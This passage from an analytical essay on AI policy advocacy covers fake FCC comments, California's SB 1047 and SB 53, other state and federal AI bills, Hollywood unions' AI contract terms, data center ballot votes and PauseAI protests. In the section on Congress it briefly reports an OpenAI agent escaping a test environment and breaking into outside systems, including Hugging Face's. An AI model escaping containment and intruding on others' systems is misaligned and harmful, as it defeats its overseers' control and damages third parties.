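People were harder on business mainly because they saw it as richer and less representative of society. Those who thought the two kinds of group were about equal on both counts judged dominance by either kind almost equally. The researchers did not assign these opinions at random, so other differences between people could contribute to the result. In a follow-up, *Public opinion towards Interest groups*, Rasmussen and Reher (2024) found that people with ties to cause groups were more sensitive to how well a hearing represented such groups.

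These results are encouraging for advocates of both forms, because people seem to want groups involved. But participants were not told whether a cause group had members, so the Institute and the League would have counted equally. Citizens might view the Institute less favorably if they knew that three foundations funded it. The scores also measure how legitimate a process looks, and a hearing can look balanced even if every cause group at it depends on the same donor.

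### When one group turns out to be fake

Astroturf exploits this goodwill. Lock and Seele gave short descriptions of organizations to participants, who had very little trust in one that used astroturf. They trusted it even less if they thought astroturfing was common, and they associated astroturfing with manipulation.

The sociologists Edward Walker and Andrew Le found in *Poisoning the Well* (2023) that exposing astroturf damages trust even in advocacy groups that have done nothing wrong. A plausible reason is that people rarely know enough about a group to tell whether it is real, so one exposed fake makes them doubt the others. If so, misconduct by either allies or opponents can hurt honest groups. A company that secretly sponsors a fake residents' association may even gain from being caught, because the scandal can reduce trust in the real residents' association opposing it.

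A group that is open about its funding is not astroturf, even if one donor pays for everything. But definitions of the term vary so much that a research review, *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (2026), proposes a matrix to sort them. Critics can therefore easily apply the word to any advocate whose funding they dislike, and some have applied it to AI safety groups.

### The 22 million comments on net neutrality

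The best-documented case in technology policy is the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 repeal of its net neutrality rules. The commission received more than 22 million comments, but in 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

Both sides of the net neutrality debate submitted fake comments. A 19-year-old college student in California submitted more than 7.7 million in favor of net neutrality. Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million comments on the same side, many of which gave mailing addresses outside the United States. On the other side, the industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, at about 50 cents each. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

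The industry's campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect people's details for marketing, to recruit real supporters. Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments on FCC’s Net Neutrality* (2021) says they used prizes such as gift cards to do it. Instead, they copied names and addresses they already had and claimed that these people had agreed to take part. One company used information stolen in a data breach. Fluent alone was responsible for about 4.8 million of the comments, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

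The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud," so they had not broken New York law. But she criticized the campaign's organizers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role. Fluent and two other lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, and three more firms settled in 2023 for a total of $615,000.

The industry's campaign fits the usual definition of astroturf. The student's comments fit it less well, since he had no hidden sponsor, but they were just as misleading to anyone counting comments. Fake comments in favor of net neutrality, the side that lost the vote, outnumbered fake comments against it by about 800,000.

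Some of the people whose names appeared on the comments found out and asked the commission's chairman, Ajit Pai, to investigate. They wrote that their identities had been "misused to express viewpoints we do not hold," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). Unlike them, future generations cannot object to what others say in their names.

There is little sign that the fake comments changed the decision. Internal industry documents described the aim as giving Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, which suggests the organizers thought he already wanted it. Federal agencies must consider public comments, as Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) points out, but they do not have to side with the majority. Fake comments can still do harm, because officials can cite millions of comments as evidence of public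 support when it suits them.

The case shows that the number of comments is almost useless as a measure of what the public wants. Even the four million or so that investigators did not call fake came from people who cared enough to write or whom a campaign had reached, so they were nothing like a random sample. A well-designed poll of 1,000 people would be a better guide to public opinion. Comments are more useful for their content, such as a description of a flaw in the draft or an account of harm that an official can check.

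Fake comments put membership groups at a disadvantage. The Institute's 40-page comment would be just as useful if every other comment in the file were fake. But the League's comments are mostly identical, so an official skimming them could not easily tell that they came from real people and were not faked by a lead generator.

Differences in wording are no longer strong evidence that different people wrote the comments, either. Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, wrote in 2021 that investigators had caught the net neutrality fraud because it was relatively crude, and warned that AI could produce convincing comments in huge numbers, which current models can easily do. Membership groups can offer evidence that is harder to fake, such as audited counts of dues-paying members in each district, or members who will meet their representative in person.

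## What staff-led groups have won and lost on AI

The best-known groups seeking safety rules for advanced AI depend on paid experts, allies and a small number of donors. They don't organize around dues-paying members, so they have no audited membership counts to offer. The clearest evidence of what such groups can do comes from California, where legislative records list the outside groups behind a bill.

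### The groups and their money

The Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco led by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, lobbies through a sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months. Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president is the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, lobbies in Washington. ControlAI started in Britain, where its staff brief legislators and ask them to sign a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems. More than 100 British parliamentarians had signed by December 2025. The signatures are good evidence that ControlAI has access to legislators, but signing does not commit them to a particular law.

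Encode looks more like a movement than the other groups do. Sneha Revanur started it in 2020, while in high school, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on accounts from anonymous supporters of California's first AI safety bill, repeats a description of Encode as a mass movement of a thousand young people. But none of these groups is known to let supporters elect its leaders.

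Very few donors provide much of the field's money. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It granted the Center for AI Safety more than $9 million in 2022 and 2023. In 2021, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper at the time, and that gift accounts for most of the institute's wealth. With that reserve, the institute is far less vulnerable to a bad year of fundraising than the Center for AI Policy was.

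Opponents look for conflicts of interest in the leaders' finances too. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hendrycks gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics used the stake to discredit his lobbying.

### SB 1047 and the veto

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. He had been attending "A.I. salons" in the city, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that typically helps write a bill, finds supporters for it and testifies.

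The third sponsor was a progressive economic group with no special interest in human extinction. Astral Codex Ten credits it with the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers that became part of the bill, and credits the three sponsors with much of the bill's detail. The post is openly partisan, but the second claim fits what sponsors normally do.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and it would have had to hire outside auditors.

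The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) lists 39 organizations that had registered support for the bill by June 2024. Most were AI safety groups, small technology companies or investors. The state council of the Service Employees International Union was one of the few with a large membership. The 19 registered opponents were nearly all business associations. Some, such as those for title insurers, fuel retailers and traffic-barricade companies, had little obvious connection with AI. Their presence suggests that the California Chamber of Commerce had rallied its usual allies.

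Google, Meta and OpenAI soon opposed the bill, as did the startup incubator Y Combinator and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, according to CalMatters (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned loudly against it. Encode's Sunny Gandhi told Fortune (2024) that he had not expected such a massive counteroffensive. Nancy Pelosi and other leading Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic came to view it favorably after lawmakers accepted some of its amendments.

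The sponsors also sought help from people with a larger following. SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, endorsed the bill, and Encode recruited more than 100 of the union's members. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, complained that some of these actors dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. This is close to what Leicht feared from a mass movement, though here a staff-led group had recruited the actors.

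The legislature passed the bill 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to FastDemocracy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected to strict standards that ignored how people would use a system. Astral Codex Ten says nobody really held the first objection, and blames the veto on wealthy donors such as the investor Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a recall election. But the Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups told legislators in 2025 that they had made the same point about small developers when they opposed SB 1047. They may not have wanted stricter rules for those developers, but Newsom did not invent the argument for his veto. The donors' lobbying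 could still have swayed him, but the evidence is their opposition to the bill and his political debts to them, and there is no record of what changed his mind.

Newsom vetoed the bill despite public support for it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Californians backed it by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Newsom could ignore that majority because it had no organized way to punish him.

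### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would advise him on AI rules. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. Supporters of the bill expected little from the group, but its final report in June 2025 called for transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and discussed the value of independent evaluations.

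Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, which at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May. After the experts reported, he added requirements to disclose safety practices. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again. The Secure AI Project, a small policy group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor.

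The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The table compares the two bills.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable; shutdown capability required | No ban on release and no shutdown requirement |
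| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| State oversight | A new board to issue rules and guidance | Existing agencies receive reports |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

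For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, SB 1047's penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the largest possible fine is less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's annual revenue.

Some of these cuts came late, when legislators dropped three provisions from earlier drafts of SB 53 to satisfy opponents: required audits from 2030, a $100 million revenue threshold and penalties of up to $10 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, although Newsom's experts had recommended covering them, as San Francisco Public Press reported in *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

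Under another late change, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, only if the theft leads to injury or death. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that stolen weights could enable catastrophe.

### Why the second bill became law

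The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The simplest explanation is that companies had less to oppose. Anthropic endorsed the bill and said it would formalize what many leading developers already did. It is therefore unclear how much the law changed. Anthropic argued that without a legal duty, companies under competitive pressure might cut back on safety work and disclosure. If so, the law's main effect is to prevent those cuts, and that effect will be hard to observe.

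Newsom's own experts also gave him a reason to sign the bill. DiFeliciantonio (2025), in *How California struck a landmark law to rein in rogue AI*, reports that the negotiations relied heavily on their recommendations. In a statement published by Encode, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, presented it as the work of "Gov. Newsom’s AI commission", which made it awkward for him to veto.

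Two other explanations are weaker. Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* says that a failed attempt in Congress to block state AI laws brought state lawmakers together to defend their powers. But California's legislators had also passed SB 1047, and it failed because the governor vetoed it. SB 53 also appeared to have a broader coalition, with the state's main labor federation and several child-safety groups among its 56 registered supporters. But that list includes Encode under three different names, as well as the Center for AI Policy, which closed that year. Unions had also supported SB 1047, and the governor still vetoed it.

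The sponsors' work on both bills is documented, and there is fairly strong reason to infer that they influenced the final law. SB 53 took much of its content from the report of an expert group that probably would not have existed without the veto of SB 1047. The sponsors' failed first bill therefore seems to have led to a law, though one with only a fraction of what they had asked for. Industry's influence on the final text is better documented, because the committee's analysis lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

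### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act applies from January 1, 2027, to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

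Illinois went further on audits. SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits. California's sponsors had twice failed to get that provision enacted.

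The contribution of staff-led groups is harder to judge in these two states, where a bill's "sponsor" is a legislator. The similarity to SB 53 suggests that California's law served as a template. If so, the California sponsors had some influence on rules in other states, even where they did little of the lobbying.

### The vote of 99 to 1

A 2025 proposal in Congress would have endangered all these laws. In May the House passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The clause would have preempted state laws without setting a federal standard to replace them. Technology companies and their trade groups lobbied for it, arguing that they could not comply with 50 different sets of rules. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the clause so that states would risk losing federal broadband money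 if they regulated AI.

AI safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, campaigned against the clause, and more than 140 organizations of many kinds signed a joint letter to Congress opposing it. Opposition from state officials mattered more to Republicans. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, and in late June, 17 Republican governors asked Senate leaders to remove the clause.

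Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was probably the decisive senator. Musicians in her state had won a law in 2024 against AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. Child-safety advocates said the exemptions were too weak, and Steve Bannon and other conservatives attacked the deal. Blackburn abandoned it within about a day. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

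That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost. With 47 senators in the Democratic caucus, opponents needed only four Republicans. The groups best placed to win those four were the ones Republicans already listened to. Blackburn explained her decision by talking about children, artists and conservatives, and did not mention losing control of AI. The evidence therefore supports giving most of the credit to governors, attorneys general, child-safety groups and the music industry.

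Safety groups may have mattered more at the beginning. The clause was a small part of a very long bill, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had voted for the bill without knowing the clause was in it. Somebody had to notice the clause and warn the people who could defeat it, which is a job for staff who read bills. Nobody has shown how much of the warning came from AI safety groups.

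After losing, supporters of preemption tried again that autumn but failed to get it into the annual defense bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Rules that did not last

Staff-led advocates had some of their earliest successes with officials who could act without a new law. Transformer credits this "inside game" with helping to produce President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

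One surviving result of that period is the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced days after the order. Its purpose was to test advanced models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its emphasis, but kept it. Like the arms control agency that outlasted the test-ban protests, it preserved some expertise in government while policy moved in the opposite direction.

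The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, was harder to undo because it is a law. Transformer says it includes testing and transparency requirements that safety advocates working within regulatory bodies pushed for. This account of the advocates' influence is a journalist's judgment, and many governments, companies and civil rights groups also shaped the act.

European lawmakers later postponed the act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit decisions. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay was a larger defeat for labor and civil rights groups than for AI safety advocates, because the duties safety advocates had cared about most, those on developers of general-purpose models, had already begun to apply in August 2025. Even so,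 commentators often count the delay as a defeat for AI safety.

### Congress in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of advanced AI, but the proposals before it have become much stronger. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

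Safety advocates disliked the bargain. One safety group objected in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the plan the best federal framework yet proposed but thought preemption would make it do more harm than good. Industry and labor groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

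In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which added independent audits and still aimed for uniform national standards. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation.

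Three major proposals were under consideration by December 4, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require a license before a company could release an advanced model.
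- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain unintended actions by their models. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three new bills would override stronger state laws, so they are much closer to the safety groups' position on preemption than the June draft was. The groups are on record objecting to that draft, but it is unclear how much they influenced the new bills. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. Trahan may have dropped preemption because advocates persuaded her, or because she no longer had a Republican partner who wanted it. The Democrats' victory in November also gave her less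 reason to compromise.

Events may explain the tougher proposals better than lobbying does. Bullock dates the change of mood in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unprecedented hacking abilities. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing advanced models the same day OpenAI admitted responsibility, although he had presumably been working on it for some time.

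Advocates can still influence what legislators do once events have made them want to act. Both FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent organizations to check companies' models, an idea that Fathom, a staff-led nonprofit, had promoted for some time. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, praised the first FRONTIER Act for this in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The bills' similarity to Fathom's proposal is good evidence that its idea was available when Congress was looking for one. Showing that Fathom put the idea in the bills would require the drafts and emails between the group and the congressional offices.

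## What unions, residents and protesters have won and lost on AI

Staff-led groups have to persuade officials to act on AI companies, and a governor can veto the bills they help pass, as Newsom did with SB 1047. Unions and residents can apply more direct pressure, because writers and actors can strike and residents can often vote on whether a company may build a data center, a huge warehouse of computers used to train and run AI models. Protest groups such as PauseAI can do neither, so they depend on getting attention.

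| | Unions | Residents' groups | Protest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | People who do the work and pay dues | People who live near a planned site | People worried about advanced AI, wherever they live |
| Leverage | They can halt production | They can vote on land use and remove local officials | They can draw press coverage and show politicians that voters care |
| Main results | Binding contract terms on AI | Local bans, limits and blocked projects | Some support from legislators, but no pause |

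### What the writers and actors won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, bargain with an alliance of the major studios and streaming services. In 2023 the WGA asked for a ban on studios using AI to write or rewrite scripts. According to VICE's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*, the studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology instead. The writers' strike that year lasted 148 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023).

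The contract that ended the writers' strike allows AI but removes much of the financial reason to replace writers with it. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that AI output does not count as a writer's work. A studio that hands a writer an AI-generated screenplay must treat her as its first writer and cannot pay her only for a rewrite. Studios must disclose any AI-generated material they give to writers. They cannot require writers to use AI software, but writers may use it if the studio agrees.

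The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days. It won what it called "informed consent" and compensation for performers when a studio makes a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of their voice or likeness. Members ratified the contract by 78 percent to 22 percent, on a turnout of 38 percent (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). The union later used these terms to get AI protections in its animated television contracts, and credited that gain to the "wave of our strike victory."

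The writers kept these protections in the next round of bargaining, in 2026, but added little to them. Studios must now give the guild written notice if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system, and the guild can ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers. The clause does not guarantee payment or let the guild stop the deal. It also binds only the studios, so an AI developer that copies scripts without a license does not have to notify the guild. The guild is opposing such copying in court, and in October 2026 it supported The New York Times in a copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

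The writers' main concern in 2026 was health insurance. The WGA won a projected $280 million in new company contributions to its health fund. Its negotiators accepted a four-year contract to get them, according to WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. That is a year longer than usual and binds the writers to these AI terms until May 2030. They ratified the deal by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). Members of a union that had recently struck over AI still put their health fund first, which matters to anyone hoping to recruit unions to a campaign on AI.

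The actors got more. Their main worry was "synthetic" performers, AI-generated characters that look like real people but don't copy anyone in particular. SAG-AFTRA had been expected to ask studios to pay into a fund whenever they used one, an idea nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that studio sources called this a nonstarter. Instead, the studios agreed that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value." They must notify the union and bargain first, and the union can take a dispute to arbitration and seek damages.

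The contract does not define "significant additional value," so the clause's strength will depend on how arbitrators interpret it. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects the uncertainty to deter studios, since bargaining and arbitration would take about a month and could disrupt a shooting schedule. That is plausible for a small role, but a studio planning a whole film around a synthetic star could start the process early.

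Other changes closed gaps in the 2023 terms. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), studios can now make a replica from ordinary film footage without scanning the actor, and the new contract gives these replicas the same protection as those made from scans. From July 2027, studios will also need an actor's consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language. More than 90 percent of those voting approved the contract, though only about 19 percent of eligible members voted, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Actors union approves 4 year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reported.

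It is harder to tell how well studios have complied with the 2023 terms. The writers' contract relies heavily on disclosure, and a writer may have no way of knowing that a draft she is given was first generated by a chatbot.

### Why a strike differs from lobbying

A lobbyist asks a legislator to impose a burden on someone else, and the legislator may lose nothing by refusing. Strikers put pressure on the company directly, and the company can end the strike by signing an agreement.

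In an invented example, an AI clause would cost a studio $60 million over the life of a contract, and a strike costs it $5 million a week. If the studio expects the strike to last more than another 12 weeks, signing is cheaper. Writers also lose income every week, so the terms depend partly on which side can hold out longer. The union can enforce the resulting contract through arbitration, and no governor has to approve it.

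The events of 2023 fit this account, since the studios offered the writers meetings about AI before the strike and binding terms after it. But the two sides were also fighting over pay and streaming income, and the actors were on strike too, so nobody can say how long the writers would have had to strike for the AI terms alone.

Unions also have a way to address Olson's free-rider problem, in which people benefit from a victory without contributing to it. Writers who work regularly for the major studios generally have to join the guild or pay it fees, whether or not they care about its campaigns. PauseAI cannot require the same of everyone who would benefit if its campaign succeeded.

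This kind of power lasts only as long as the workers are hard to replace. If a studio could finish a series with digital replicas while the cast was on strike, the strike would cost it less each week. The actors' 2026 contract therefore bars studios from using an actor's replica during a strike if that use requires her consent and she could refuse to work. Video game performers won a similar protection in 2025 after striking for almost eleven months, mainly over AI. The actors' clause does not stop studios from using synthetics, which need nobody's consent, although the bargaining rules still apply to them.

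A contract also covers only the companies that sign it and the people who work for them. To protect anyone else, a union has to lobby, and unions have a mixed record at that. In September 2024, twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed AB 2602, a California bill sponsored by SAG-AFTRA. It lets performers get out of contracts that allow a digital replica to do their work if the contract is vague about how the company will use the replica and the performer was not represented by a lawyer or union. The major studios had already accepted consent rules in the 2023 contract, so the bill added little to their obligations.

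A year later Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill backed by California's main labor federation. It would have required employers to warn workers about software that decides matters such as pay and discipline, and barred them from firing someone based on that software alone. SB 7 covered employers in every industry, most of whom had never agreed to such terms. Two bills are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that unions may find it easier to extend terms they have already won in bargaining than to win new ones through legislation.

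### How residents fight a data center

Residents usually organize because of a particular site. In Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, the mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement with the developer Applied Digital in July 2025. Michael Swartz, a software developer who lives there, told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, that residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began that September. Swartz worried about noise because an elementary school is within about a mile of the site. He says the city council did not let him speak at a meeting, so he found other residents who objected, and they formed Voices of Harwood. Applied Digital says it holds many more public meetings than the law requires.

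The group mainly tried to change the town's charter. By January 2026 its members had drafted an amendment that would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large industrial project. They chose an amendment because they thought it would be stronger than an ordinance. Elsewhere, residents have used zoning, which determines what people may build on each piece of land. A company that wants to build a data center on farmland often needs the local government to rezone the land, and in many places residents can force a public vote if they gather enough signatures.

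Local groups also help one another. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots movement, supported ten cities and villages with ballot measures to restrict large data centers in their charters. All ten measures passed, several with more than 70 percent of the vote. Campaigns also seem to share wording. Four Ohio cities voted to ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, the same limit as in a proposed statewide ban described earlier in Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures*. Black environmental groups had fought data centers for years before the 2026 campaign, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026).

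### Forty votes out of forty-one

On November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local measures on data centers and went against the industry on 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The measures varied widely in strength.

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full or partial bans | 17 |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter-approval requirements or financial guarantees | 5 |
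| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 |
| Defeated rezonings and other steps toward construction | 6 |
| Defeated non-binding statements of support | 7 |

Nine of the 40 results were only advisory, including all seven in Illinois. Four of the others came from rezoning questions in Wilmington, Ohio.

Three of the measures that passed show how differently they work:

- Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day.
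- Janesville, Wisconsin, requires a vote before anyone builds a project costing more than $450 million on the site of a former General Motors plant. A developer had proposed an $8 billion data center campus there, according to Ballotpedia (2026).
- Perry, Ohio, lets developers of very large data centers seek certain tax breaks only if they give the community financial guarantees.

Grove City and Janesville have not banned anything, and a developer could still win a vote in either place. In Perry, a company with enough money can meet the condition.

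Other counts differ slightly. Rogelberg cites a tally of 45 measures by the firm Redbud Consulting, and *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives* (Teale, 2026) puts the number at more than 40, but both report a single win for the industry. Ruddock writes of thirteen states, whereas Bonatesta's list covers ten, perhaps because six other local votes took place earlier in 2026, all won by opponents of data centers. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Bonatesta counts three full bans there, while *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five towns with "outright bans." The difference may arise because Bonatesta treats a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

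The exception was Harwood, where the amendment lost by 325 votes to 105. The result is weak evidence that the town wanted a data center. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, points out that the amendment would not have affected the project already under way and also covered other large developments. The mayor argued that the reviews would cost too much for a small city. The amendment's supporters blamed a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

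The 41 places were not a random sample of American towns, since a question usually reaches the ballot only where people are already fighting about it. But the opposition extends well beyond them. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. With opinion this lopsided, the organizers probably contributed more by getting the question onto the ballot and writing it well than by changing minds.

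Most of them also had the advantage of defending the status quo, which Baumgartner and colleagues found so valuable. A town without a data center stays that way if the rezoning fails. Local officials have good reason to fear these voters. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. No staff-led group working on AI has that power over the officials it lobbies.

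### What the protest groups have achieved

In 2026 PauseAI ran its first campaign coordinated across 12 of its national groups. Da Rui and Fournes call its London protest that February, which drew about 300 people, the largest AI safety protest up to then. PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leaders.

Da Rui and Fournes say they use protests mainly to show politicians how large and serious their constituency is, and they cite Tilly's four qualities of a powerful protest, which include unity and numbers. PauseAI is strong on unity because everyone marches for the same treaty. It is weak on numbers. Its London crowd was smaller than even the disappointing one in Wouters and Walgrave's experiment with Belgian politicians. PauseAI US's director, Holly Elmore, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting," according to Transformer.

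Stop AI, based in the San Francisco Bay Area, is more confrontational. It wants a permanent ban on AI that surpasses humans, and police have arrested members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. A senior member of the group allegedly made the threat that sent those offices into lockdown in November 2025. Stop AI condemned violence, but the episode is close to what Leicht had feared from fringe protest.

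In 2025 a few activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligent AI. Michael Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, had found a one-day PauseAI protest too easy to ignore. He thought a company would respond only to people who came back every day and were "actually being annoying." Hunger strikes show great commitment, but that was the one quality that had no clear effect on the Belgian politicians. The strikers were also pressing companies, which lose no production when outsiders fast, and the companies kept developing their models.

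The most ambitious plan is a march on Washington. On the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, people can pledge to join the march, which will go ahead only if 100,000 sign up. The condition is sensible because it spares supporters the embarrassment of a tiny crowd and gives them reason to believe that others will come. But the target is more than 300 times the turnout at PauseAI's February protest.

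These groups have won some attention from politicians. In August 2025 PauseAI published a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The letter shows that PauseAI has access to politicians, and it may have embarrassed Google, but no government has agreed to a pause. Da Rui and Fournes base their case on what PauseAI has built and could do later. Their claim that a movement must exist before the opportunity to use it arises is reasonable, but it makes PauseAI hard to evaluate, because one would expect no results yet whether the strategy is working or failing.

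### What a data center vote means for AI safety

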